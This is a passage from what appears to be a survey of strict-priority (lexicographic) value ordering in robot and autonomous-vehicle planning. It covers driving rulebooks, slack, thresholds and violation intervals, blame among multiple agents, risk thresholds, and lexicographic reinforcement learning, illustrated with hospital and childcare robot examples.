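Where a priority exists, it can override any difference in degree. In a simulated emergency, Censi and colleagues had a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detect two oncoming vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. It could not stop in time. When the rulebook measured all collisions by impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those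 that others caused, it stayed in its lane, where the impact was faster, and it would have done so however large the difference in speed.

nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including some for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. They considered only human safety's place at the top settled. They thought public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should determine the other important priorities.

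### How rulebooks compare with human judgement

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a rulebook ranks driving behaviour as people do. They simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios, then showed pairs of videos to 65 people with driving experience in North America and asked them to choose the more reasonable driving in each pair. Helou and colleagues calculated an overall ranking from the resulting 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs.

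Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. Helou and colleagues compared it with models that learned from the judgements and used the same 14 measures of violation.

| Method | Agreement with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it can compare | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for the other pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
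| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The logistic regression is a weighted sum of violations with weights fitted to the data. A priority order that experts wrote in advance therefore did about as well as fitted weights. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right.

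The rulebook did less well where people agreed most, so some of its mistakes must have seemed obvious to them. On pairs where more than 90% of participants made the same choice, the rulebook with its decision tree was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the weighted sum and 93.3% for the random forest.

A strict ranking can be oversensitive to small violations of a higher rule. In one case, a car could either stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road or pass much too close to a vehicle on its right. Driving on the correct side was the higher rule in the rulebook, so the close pass ranked better. All 14 participants who saw videos of both options chose the one in which the car strayed onto the wrong side. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below some threshold, which one could learn from such data.

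Another pair shows why the researchers didn't recommend weights alone. Both the weighted sum and the random forest preferred hitting a pedestrian to hitting a vehicle, although 29 of 34 participants chose the reverse. The rulebook agreed with the majority because it gave top priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians. Strict priority helped when comparing very different harms, but not when comparing a slight lapse with a serious one.

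These percentages measure agreement, and a majority can be wrong about what a car ought to do. In the videos, other road users did not react to the car, and it was not always clear whether a collision had happened. But these limitations are unlikely to explain why everyone judged a slight drift across the road to be better than a near miss.

### Slack and its paradoxes

The usual remedy is slack, a loss the planner tolerates on a higher-ranked value to do better on a lower-ranked one. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering*, use it to sort data into groups. They let the result fall short of the best achievable score on the more important objective by a certain factor if this improves the next objective. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the everyday example of arriving "at most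 20% slower than the fastest I could".

Suppose the hospital robot has three routes past the ward, quiet ranks above punctuality, and the designer tolerates a difference of 1 decibel.

| Route | Decibels above the limit | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |

If the tolerance is applied by treating any two routes within 1 decibel of each other as equally quiet, the ranking is circular and every route loses to another. B beats A, because they differ by only 0.8 decibels and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A is quieter by 1.6 decibels, which exceeds the tolerance.

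A circular ranking is especially harmful for a robot that improves its plan while it has time, keeping the current plan until it finds a better one. This robot could switch from A to B to C and back to A indefinitely. Its final route would depend on when it ran out of time.

The planner can avoid the circle by measuring slack from the best available plan. The quietest route is A, at 0 decibels above the limit, so the planner keeps the routes up to 1 decibel, A and B, and chooses B because it is faster. If a cleaner then closes the corridor that A uses, the quietest remaining route is B, at 0.8 decibels, so the planner keeps the routes up to 1.8 decibels and chooses C. Losing A makes the robot switch from B to a louder route, even though it would not have taken A.

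This is sometimes reasonable. Someone who wants a trip to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time should accept a later arrival when traffic slows every route, because their standard depends on which routes are available. But the noise of route C disturbs a patient's sleep equally whether or not the robot had a quieter alternative.

Slack measured from the best plan also weakens two advantages of strict priority. A robot with a value base can explain its choice by comparing two plans and naming the level that decides between them. Here, B and C differ by less than the tolerance and C is faster, so a nurse who compares them will expect C. To explain B, the robot has to mention A, which it also rejected. And if the robot's search misses A, the quietest route, it will measure the other plans against the wrong standard and choose C without any sign of an error.

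Within the tolerance, the planner considers only the lower value. If another route were 0.99 decibels too loud and saved half a second compared with A, the planner would prefer it to A. Slack limits how much quiet the robot can give up but sets no minimum for the gain in return. If two routes are equally late and differ by half a decibel, they tie under the tolerance, so the robot might take the louder one for no gain. A designer can prevent this by having the planner compare tied plans again without slack.

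Slack is also difficult to set for robots that learn their behaviour. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that an early algorithm with slack is guaranteed to reach the desired policy only if the slacks are chosen appropriately, and that such slacks are usually too tight to reflect what users want. Larger slacks can still work in practice, but without the guarantee. A small loss at each step can add up to a large one over a long task.

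Slack does not make planning easier to compute. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites an earlier result by Pineda and colleagues showing that optimizing one objective with limits on the others can be rewritten as a series of lexicographic problems with slack. An efficient method for slack would therefore also solve those constrained problems, but the paper leaves finding one to future work.

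### Fixed thresholds

Both paradoxes arise because the verdict on a plan depends on other plans. Wongpiromsarn avoids this by giving each rule in a rulebook a fixed threshold and counting only the excess. Wongpiromsarn designed the method for uncertain outcomes, but the threshold works in the same way when outcomes are certain. A violation $v$ with threshold $\gamma$ counts as

$$\max(v-\gamma,\,0).$$

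With a threshold of 1 decibel, A and B count as 0 and C counts as 0.6. The robot chooses B because B is faster than A, and it still chooses B if A is closed. Such rankings can't contain cycles, because each plan has its own numbers and the planner compares them lexicographically.

The designer has to accept that everything below the threshold is equally good. Wongpiromsarn proves that a plan below every threshold is always optimal. If the hospital robot also had a two-minute delay threshold, B would be optimal, and a silent route that arrived on time would rank no higher. Adding the exact noise and delay as further values at the bottom of the order would let the robot choose the better route.

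Small changes in a threshold can change what the robot does. In one of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car can avoid pedestrians who step into the road by either braking to a stop or moving one metre out of its lane. If the tolerance for leaving the lane is less than a metre, braking is better. Otherwise the car should move over, since that doesn't hold up traffic.

A threshold does not reduce oversensitivity to differences between violations that exceed it. With a threshold of 1, violations of 3.005 and 3.006 become 2.005 and 2.006, and the difference of 0.001 still determines which plan is chosen. This matters most when all available plans are bad.

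### Violation intervals

Halder and colleagues divide the whole scale of violation into violation intervals, and the planner treats all violations within an interval as equally bad. They point out that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h is practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. Full compliance has its own interval, numbered 0. The designer chooses thresholds $\alpha_1<\alpha_2<\dots<\alpha_{m-1}$ for the rest. A violation up to $\alpha_1$ gets the number 1, one above that and up to $\alpha_2$ gets the number 2, and so on, with anything above the last threshold getting $m$. The intervals can have different widths, and the planner compares their numbers lexicographically.

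With thresholds at 1, 2 and 3 decibels, routes A, B and C get the numbers 0, 1 and 2 for noise. The robot takes A, or B if A is closed, and C only if both are closed. B ranks above C whatever else is available. The robot accepts a three-minute delay to avoid 0.8 decibels because even the smallest violation is in a different interval from full compliance. A designer who considers 0.8 decibels negligible should raise the noise limit itself.

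The same thresholds put 3.005 and 3.006 in one interval, so the lower-priority value decides and the plan with violations of 3.006 and 2 wins. However, a small difference still decides the ranking if it crosses a threshold. A route that is 0.99 decibels too loud beats one that is 1.01 decibels too loud, no matter how much more delay it causes, while routes at 1.01 and 1.99 are treated as equally loud although they are much further apart.

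No choice of thresholds removes this problem. If each route in a series were a hundredth of a decibel louder than the one before and tied with it, and ties carried over from one pair to the next, the quietest route would tie with the loudest. A method that distinguishes quiet from loud must therefore either treat some neighbouring routes as unequal or give up the rule that ties carry over, as pairwise slack does. The designer can only try to put the thresholds where they do little harm, such as at a legal limit or the level where noise tends to wake people.

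When a set of intervals has a priority level to itself, it ranks plans the same way as a series of yes-or-no thresholds, because an interval's number is the number of thresholds that a plan violates. The value bases of Grandi and colleagues can therefore already express strict priority with degrees of this kind, if they rank by counting. Intervals are shorter to write down and allow the use of a much faster planner.

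### Packing the levels into one number

Halder and colleagues can turn the ranking into a single integer by writing each value's interval number in binary and putting the numbers side by side, with the most important value on the left. Debreu's theorem does not rule this out because the intervals leave only finitely many grades.

In their running example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Collision has the grades 0 and 1, which need one binary digit. Progress has grades from 0 to 6, which need three digits, and lane keeping has grades from 0 to 3, which need two. Moving a number to the left in binary multiplies it by a power of two, so the score is

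$$s = 32\cdot\text{collision}+4\cdot\text{progress}+\text{lane}.$$

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| e: keeps to the lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
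| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

Lower scores are better, so the car passes the vehicle and returns to its lane. The smallest whole-number weights that would preserve the order are 1, 4 and 28. Using 32 instead of 28 leaves a few numbers unused but gives each value its own group of binary digits. The first group that differs between two scores then identifies the deciding value. For example, the scores of a and e first differ in the middle group, so progress is the deciding value.

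The car makes slightly more progress on trajectory c than on a, so c would rank above a on the exact measurements. With intervals, a ranks above c, because both amounts of progress fall into the same interval and a strays less from the lane. Halder and colleagues call this order inversion. They use the term order relaxation for cases where intervals turn a strict preference into a tie. Intervals can also preserve the exact order.

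A simulation of a simple system with eight conflicting rules compared the best plans when violations were grouped into intervals with the best plans when violations were measured exactly. In one scenario with five intervals per rule, the planner violated the second rule more than necessary. This let it satisfy the third rule, which was impossible under exact measurement. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the excess violation fell as the total number of intervals rose from 8 to 160.

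Halder and colleagues treat this excess as an error, which makes sense if the goal is the exact lexicographic optimum. But they introduced intervals partly because exact comparison is too sensitive, and a less sensitive planner should break one rule slightly more to keep the next. Making the intervals very narrow removes the error but makes the planner oversensitive again. The experiment therefore shows how closely intervals can imitate exact priority, but a designer can't use it to choose their width.

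### A test in traffic

Halder and colleagues then tested the method on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for comparing motion planners. Their planner draws up to 1,000 random sequences of steering and acceleration, scores the resulting trajectories, and draws the next round mostly from near the better ones. After 20 rounds it returns the best trajectory it has found, which may not be the best possible.

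The comparison method used the same sampling but went through the levels one at a time, discarding every trajectory that did worse on an earlier level.

| | Single score | Level by level |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 0.38 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Scenarios without a feasible plan | none | 51.3% |

In the other scenarios, the two methods found plans of almost identical quality. The single-score method was about thirteen times as fast, and it always produced a plan because it didn't have to meet constraints from earlier levels.

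The failures in half of the scenarios are due more to random sampling than to the level-by-level method in general. The best trajectory from one level always meets the constraints for the next, so a planner that kept it would always have a plan, though it might still miss improvements on the lower levels. Planning with the single score is also not yet fast enough for the simulated car, which acts in steps of 0.2 seconds and should ideally have a new plan for each step.

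The car had twelve rules. The first limited its speed and steering, and the second forbade collisions. Lower-priority rules included making way for ambulances, keeping a safe distance, staying in the lane, giving way at junctions, obeying the speed limit, accelerating gently and arriving on schedule. In one scenario, the car moved to the right to let an ambulance pass, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

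Each of the ten lower rules had 31 violation intervals, so with the two yes-or-no rules the score needed only 52 binary digits, which fit in an ordinary computer number. The designers still had to tune by hand how large a violation each rule's intervals should cover, because the rules measure such different things as distance, speed and comfort. But they could tune the intervals one rule at a time, which they could not do with weights.

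Only some of these driving rules concern ethics. Making way for an ambulance protects somebody's life, while gentle acceleration is mostly about comfort. The test measured how well and how fast the planner followed a given order, not whether people would endorse the order or the intervals. Halder and colleagues propose that a human operator or an automatic check approve each manoeuvre that breaks a rule. Without approval, the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

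The rule against collisions, the most important ethical rule of the twelve, had no degrees. If every trajectory leads to a collision, they all get the same grade, and the car chooses between them using the lower rules. It might then stay in its lane and hit somebody at full speed when it could have left the lane and hit them more slowly. Halder and colleagues note that other divisions are possible. Dividing the impact energy that Censi and colleagues measure into a few intervals would make the car brake for a worthwhile reduction in harm, without letting a negligible reduction override every other rule.

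## Priority when outcomes are uncertain or depend on others

The car in Halder and colleagues' tests predicts one outcome for each trajectory, so it can rank trajectories by ranking outcomes. Ranking is harder for the childcare robot Rob because Adam and Beth can also move toys. If Rob gives a toy to Beth, she may keep it or give it away, or Adam may take it from her, and each leads to a different history.

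Grandi and colleagues distinguish joint plans, which specify every agent's actions, from individual plans, which specify only one agent's. A joint plan produces a single history, which the value base ranks as usual. An individual plan is compatible with many histories, so the robot needs a rule for comparing sets of histories.

### The best case and the worst case

The robot can judge each individual plan by the best history that could result from it (optimistic comparison) or by the worst (pessimistic comparison). Either way, it considers everything the other agents could do within a fixed number of moments, however unlikely, and compares the selected histories by counting the values satisfied on each level.

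Pessimistic comparison gives Rob no guidance if he starts with all the toys. When two agents try to move the same toy at once, it stays where it is. In the worst case, Adam reaches for every toy just as Rob hands it over, so neither child ends up with anything, and Adam's attempts also violate the property value. All of Rob's plans tie because the children could cause an equally bad result if he did nothing or tried to take toys from them.

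Optimistic comparison at least stops Rob from taking toys from the children, because this violates the property value even in the best case. But it fails in another example, where several agents share a bin that somebody should empty. In the best case somebody else empties it, so doing nothing ranks as high as emptying it, and the bin may stay full if every agent reasons this way.

Grandi and colleagues prove that both failures are general. Optimistic comparison can't distinguish between individual plans if each could still be part of a best joint plan, and pessimistic comparison can't if each could still be part of a worst one. A busy hospital corridor comes close to the second case, since somebody could in principle run into the robot whatever it does.

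### Anticipating blame

A robot can also ask what it would be responsible for. Grandi and colleagues define two kinds of blame that an agent can anticipate before it acts:

- An agent is actively blameworthy for violating a value if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do, although some joint plan would have satisfied the value.
- An agent is passively blameworthy if the others might act in such a way that its plan violates the value, while a different plan of its own would have satisfied it.

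Similarly, an agent is actively praiseworthy for a value that its plan guarantees, and passively praiseworthy for a value that it could have violated but didn't.

| Plan | Value | Blame | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bin alone | somebody empties the bin | passive | none |
| Empty the bin | somebody empties the bin | none | active and passive |
| Rob takes a toy from a child | property | active and passive | none |
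| Rob takes nothing | property | none | passive |

The robot now has a reason to empty the bin, and Rob has a reason to leave the children's toys alone. If Adam snatches a toy, he violates the property value, but Rob is not to blame because none of Rob's plans would have stopped Adam from trying.

However, passive blame is easy to incur. Suppose Rob has one toy and gives it to Beth. He is passively blameworthy for leaving Adam without a toy, since he could have given it to Adam. He is even passively blameworthy for leaving Beth without one, because Adam might take the toy from her a moment later, and Rob could have prevented this by handing it over one moment later. The definition requires only that Adam could take the toy, not that he is likely to.

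Rob therefore still has to compare plans that each expose him to some blame, and Grandi and colleagues don't define a way to rank them. They prove that checking whether an agent is blameworthy for a single value is PSPACE-complete, so any reasonable ranking based on blame would be at least as hard to compute.

### Minimising regret

Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, ranks plans by passive responsibility. The simplest version lists every violation the agent could be responsible for in any outcome, and ranks the plan with the less serious list higher. Parker shows that this can favour a plan that is worse in every case. Suppose one plan always violates exactly one of three values, and which one depends on another agent. A second plan always violates the two most important values. The first plan's list has three violations and the second's has only two, so the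 second plan is ranked higher.

Regret avoids this mistake because it treats each outcome separately. For every outcome, the agent works out what it could have changed by acting differently if the others had still acted as they did. It then judges the plan by the outcome with the most serious regret. In a stricter version, consistent regret, the agent must have been able to change all those things at once with a single alternative plan.

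Parker compared the methods in a simulation with two agents, four values and four possible actions for each agent. Each agent acted once, and chance determined which values each pair of actions satisfied. Parker ran every pairing of methods 100,000 times. The table gives the average score when both agents used the same method, and when one agent chose at random.

| Method | Same values, same method | Conflicting values, same method | Same values, random partner |
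|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Pessimistic | 14.6 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

Optimists with the same values do well together because they aim for the same outcome. They lose this advantage when each agent's most important value is worth nothing to the other, and they do badly with a random partner. A planner that could choose both agents' actions averaged 48.5 with shared values and 44.4 with conflicting ones, far more than any pair of separate agents.

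People in a hospital corridor don't follow the robot's value base, so the results with the random partner are probably the best guide to how the methods would perform there, though people don't act at random either. Parker's agents scored outcomes with weights such as 40, 10, 0 and −50, so the experiment doesn't test strict priority.

### When harm is a matter of probability

None of these methods uses the probabilities of the other agents' actions. A robot with good estimates of those probabilities could use them, but this would turn yes-or-no values into graded ones. A plan with several possible histories would satisfy "never dangerous" with some probability, even though each history either satisfies or violates it.

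The obvious way to extend a value base to uncertain outcomes is to rank plans by their probability of satisfying the top value and consult the next value only if those probabilities are equal. This brings back the oversensitivity of strict priority, even though none of the values is graded. Suppose the hospital robot has a 0.0200% chance of knocking into a patient on one route and a 0.0201% chance on another, which is ten minutes faster. Under strict priority, the robot takes the slower route. Over a million deliveries, this prevents one accident on average and adds ten million minutes of delay, or about 19 years.

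A designer will want to ignore differences this small, or to ignore small risks altogether. Philosophers have studied the consequences of doing so, because any moral theory with absolute prohibitions faces the same difficulty.

### Small risks that add up

Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them. They ask how sure the rescuers must be that the skier is guilty if it is absolutely wrong to kill an innocent person.

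Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which some reason outweighs any quantity of a lesser good. An action that would do a great deal of lesser good has a probability $p$ of violating the higher reason. Huemer considers three possible policies:

- Tolerate no risk, so that any $p$ above 0 rules the action out. Almost every action then becomes wrong. Somebody who may never break a promise, for instance, can't do anything, since any action might break a promise that they have forgotten.
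- Tolerate any risk short of certainty. The prohibition then almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain.
- Tolerate risks below some threshold $t$.

The threshold seems the most sensible, but small risks add up. Suppose the hospital robot may take any risk of harm below 1%, and each delivery has an independent risk of 0.9%. Each delivery is then permissible. The risk of harming somebody in at least one of two deliveries is $1-0.991^2$, or about 1.8%, which exceeds the threshold. For 100 deliveries it is

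$$1-0.991^{100}\approx 0.60.$$

The robot is therefore permitted to make each delivery but not all of them. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. Criminal courts face a similar problem. With any standard of proof below certainty, they will convict some innocent people over enough trials, even if each conviction meets the standard.

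Thresholds cause the opposite problem for goods that one should promote. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor has $20,000 and believes that great art outweighs any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Neither gift is justified alone, but together they raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor should make both.

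The result depends on what the planner counts as one plan. A robot that plans one delivery at a time accepts all 100, whereas a robot that plans the whole day's schedule rejects it. The designer could apply the 1% limit to a longer period, but the longer the period, the closer the allowed risk per delivery gets to zero. Keeping 100 deliveries within 1% requires a risk of about 0.01% each. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day for ten years and the limit covers its whole working life, each delivery may carry a risk of about 3 in 100 million.

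### Replies to the argument

Huemer considers whether an absolute ban could apply only to intended harm. Military pilots may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but they may know that they don't intend it to. Huemer objects that if the ban protects only innocent people, the agent may still be unsure whether a particular person is innocent. A planner could check for intended harm by inspecting which effects its plan relies on as means to the goal, as in Lindner and colleagues' version of the principle of double effect. But a ban on intended harm would be of little use to a hospital robot, because the harm it might cause would nearly always be accidental.

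Other replies question how critics represent strict priority. If a death is treated as infinitely bad, multiplying its badness by any probability above zero still gives an infinitely bad result. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but may cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the safest drug, but on this calculation all three are equally bad.

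Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), avoids this by giving each kind of value its own number. The doctor then compares the expected loss of life first and chooses the safest drug. A value base that ranks plans by probability, level by level, works the same way.

Separate numbers don't solve the problem of tiny differences in risk, so Lee-Stronach also allows agents to ignore risks that are small enough (de minimis risks). Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring small chances of violating a duty lets absolutist theories give guidance under risk. But if "small enough" means below a certain probability, the 100 deliveries raise the same problem as before.

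Smith therefore proposes another measure, normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how probable it is. Sudden brake failure in a robot would be abnormal because it would call for an explanation, whereas an unsteady patient stumbling into the robot's path would be an ordinary event on a ward. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. If brake failure would be abnormal on any one delivery, it would also be abnormal for the brakes to fail on at least one of 100 deliveries. The robot may then ignore the risk of brake failure both for each delivery and for the whole schedule, which removes the contradiction.

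However, this could permit too much. If each delivery has a 0.9% risk of an abnormal accident, the robot has a 60% chance of hurting somebody in 100 deliveries, and a hospital has good reason to care about that. Smith's framework also includes probabilities, but it uses normic risk to decide which outcomes an agent may ignore. A safety engineer would probably want to set that limit by frequency.

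### Lexicographic decision processes

Engineers usually model chance with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

A lexicographic Markov decision process has several rewards in order of priority. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected total of reward $i$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\Pi_1$ contain every policy. The planner goes through the rewards in order and keeps

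$$\Pi_{i+1}=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_i:\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi_i}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\varepsilon_i\Big\}.$$

With $\varepsilon_i=0$, only the best policies for each reward survive to the next step, as strict priority requires. A positive $\varepsilon_i$ allows slack measured from the best available policy, which brings paradoxes. To include the value "never dangerous", a designer can give a reward of −1 the first time the robot endangers somebody and 0 otherwise. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected total is minus the probability that the robot endangers somebody, so the process ranks policies by that probability.

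Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced this model in 2015. Their version included slack and allowed the priority order to depend on the state. They applied it to a semi-autonomous car that has to balance travel time against how much of the driving it does itself.

Reinforcement learning programs learn from experience, so they don't have to be given the transition probabilities that planners need. According to Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, researchers first combined reinforcement learning with lexicographic priorities in 1998, and Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed a general framework in 2022. One family of methods in that framework estimates the value of each action for each objective and discards actions that do badly on the more important objectives. These methods require a list of possible actions, so they don't work for a robot that can choose any speed or angle.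 Another family adjusts the policy directly and can handle continuous actions, but Qiu and colleagues find it sensitive to its settings.

### Learning without giving up higher objectives

Qiu and colleagues start from a standard method for improving a policy, usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. For each objective $i$, the program estimates a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which changing those numbers would improve the objective fastest. A small change in direction $d$ improves objective $i$ if $g_i\cdot d$ is positive and harms it if negative. The program therefore looks for the direction closest to the gradient of the least important objective, subject to $g_i\cdot d\ge0$ for all objectives.

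Suppose a policy has only two adjustable numbers. Safety improves fastest in the direction $(1,0)$ and speed in the direction $(-1,1)$. Following the speed gradient would reduce safety, because the dot product of the two directions is −1. The closest direction that doesn't reduce safety is $(0,1)$, so the program changes only the second number. The robot gets faster, and to a first approximation its safety stays the same.

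This method can stop before the robot is as safe as possible, because it only avoids making the robot less safe. At each update, the program therefore picks a number $N$ at random and works only on the $N$ most important objectives, so it sometimes works on safety alone. Qiu and colleagues call this subproblem exploration.

They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. They compared it with Tercan and Prabhu's projection method and the policy method of Skalse and colleagues. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, and higher scores are better.

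| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle, which lowered its goal score considerably. In a test with two goals, it completed all the tasks regardless of which goal had priority. Without subproblem exploration, the agent reached the less important goal but failed at the more important one under both priority orders.

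But strict priority would rank the full method last in this table, because it scores 98 on the most important task and the others score 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to random exploration during training and count the task as completed. That is reasonable, but it means they allowed a tolerance when judging a method designed for strict priority.

The same issue arises in a test with a simulated humanoid, where staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving effort third. Compared with ordinary training on a weighted sum, LPPG-RL raised the forward score from 62 to 108 and cut the effort penalty from 27 to 16. The humanoid was arguably better overall, but its score for staying upright, the top priority, was slightly lower, at 543 compared with 571. Qiu and colleagues explain that random sampling leaves only part of the training for the top objective.

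### Learning from recorded data

A robot that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, which is unacceptable if they hurt people. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy on a fixed set of recordings, some of which may contain unsafe behaviour. The policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the program can't evaluate actions that aren't in the recordings.

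Training first reduces a safety cost and then raises the task reward. To stop the second phase from undoing the first, the program uses a weighted sum, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ itself. It raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost exceeds a budget and lowers it when the cost is within the budget. With several safety costs, the program reduces them in order of priority before raising the reward.

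Yang and colleagues compared the single-cost version of LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 simulated tasks, such as running below a speed limit. LexiSafe stayed within the budget (a cost below 1) on all 12 tasks, as did two of the other methods. The closest competitor was LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and performance.

| | LexiSafe reward | LexiSafe cost | LSPC-O reward | LSPC-O cost |
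|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks from Safety Gymnasium | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Seven tasks from Bullet Safety Gym | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

LexiSafe earned more reward than LSPC-O but had more than four times its safety cost on the first group of tasks and more than twice its safety cost on the second. If lower cost had strict priority, LSPC-O would rank higher on both. Yang and colleagues treat all costs within the budget as equally safe, so the budget acts as a fixed threshold.

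The budget also limits the average cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that collides on one trip in a hundred stays within the budget, so small risks can add up here too. The guarantee allows an error $\varepsilon$ above the budget, and halving that error takes roughly four times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that the recordings cover the situations the robot will meet.

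In a driving simulation with separate costs for crashes and speeding, the multi-cost version of LexiSafe first brought whichever cost ranked higher within its budget, then the other cost, and then increased the reward. Yang and colleagues also trained policies on weighted sums in which crashes counted between 10 and 5,000 times as much as speeding, but none matched LexiSafe's safety. This suggests that weights are hard to tune on recorded data, though the comparison can't separate the effect of ordering the phases from the effect of adjusting $\lambda$ automatically.

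### Looking back from each outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to risk, based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines each possible outcome of its decision and asks whether, looking back, it could defend the decision given what it knew at the time. For example, a company that spends its money on a promising drug can defend this even if the drug fails, because it accepted that risk for a chance to save lives. If it made a beauty product instead, it would have to regret missing that chance.

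Kolker and colleagues apply this to several moral theories at once. An outcome of plan A counts against plan A under a theory if two conditions hold:

1. Some outcome of another plan B does better according to the theory.
2. Plan B also had the better prospects according to the theory before anyone acted.

The second condition excludes bad luck. For each theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against a plan. It then adds these totals across all theories to get the plan's non-acceptability, and chooses the plan with the lowest value.

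Their main example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. If Hal waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his probability of surviving is $0.4^2=0.16$. If he steals Carla's insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. The planner uses a utilitarian theory, under which each death counts as −10, and a theory that forbids stealing.

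Stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4. Under the utilitarian theory, Hal would regret waiting with a probability of 0.84, the chance that he dies if he waits. Under the ban on stealing, he would regret stealing in every outcome, so the probability is 1. The designer can treat the theories as equally important or rank them. If a plan is better under a more important theory, a less important one can't count against it.

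| Priority | Non-acceptability of waiting | Non-acceptability of stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories equally important | 0.84 | 1 | wait |
| Utilitarian theory first | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Ban on stealing first | 0 | 1 | wait |

In a longer simulation, Hal acts in ten-minute steps and again has a 60% chance of dying in each step without insulin. One theory is based only on Hal's welfare and another only on Carla's. When the two theories are equally important, Hal steals, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally important ban on stealing raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but he still steals.

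The increase of 0.128 matches the chance that Hal reaches Carla's house without being arrested and survives two steps, $0.8\times0.4\times0.4$. The attempt usually fails, most often because he dies before he can steal anything, so the ban matters less here than in the shorter example.

If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal must stay home, since any risk to her rules out stealing. If his own welfare ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to her. Ranking the theories thus leads back to the zero-risk policy that Huemer criticises.

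Treating theories as equally important also has a problem, because non-acceptability measures how likely regret is under each theory, not how serious. Suppose the hospital robot has one theory about safety and another about punctuality. One plan is perfectly safe but certain to arrive a minute late, and another arrives on time but has a 50% chance of injuring somebody. The late plan has a non-acceptability of 1, because the robot is certain to regret it under the punctuality theory. The dangerous plan scores only 0.5, so the robot chooses it. A single theory covering both safety and punctuality could prevent this, but the designer would have to decide how to weigh injuries against minutes. Ranking safety above punctuality would also prevent it, but would make the robot oversensitive to tiny differences in risk again.

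The procedure is also slow for large problems because the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Hal's longer dilemma has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner solved it in under a tenth of a second. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny.
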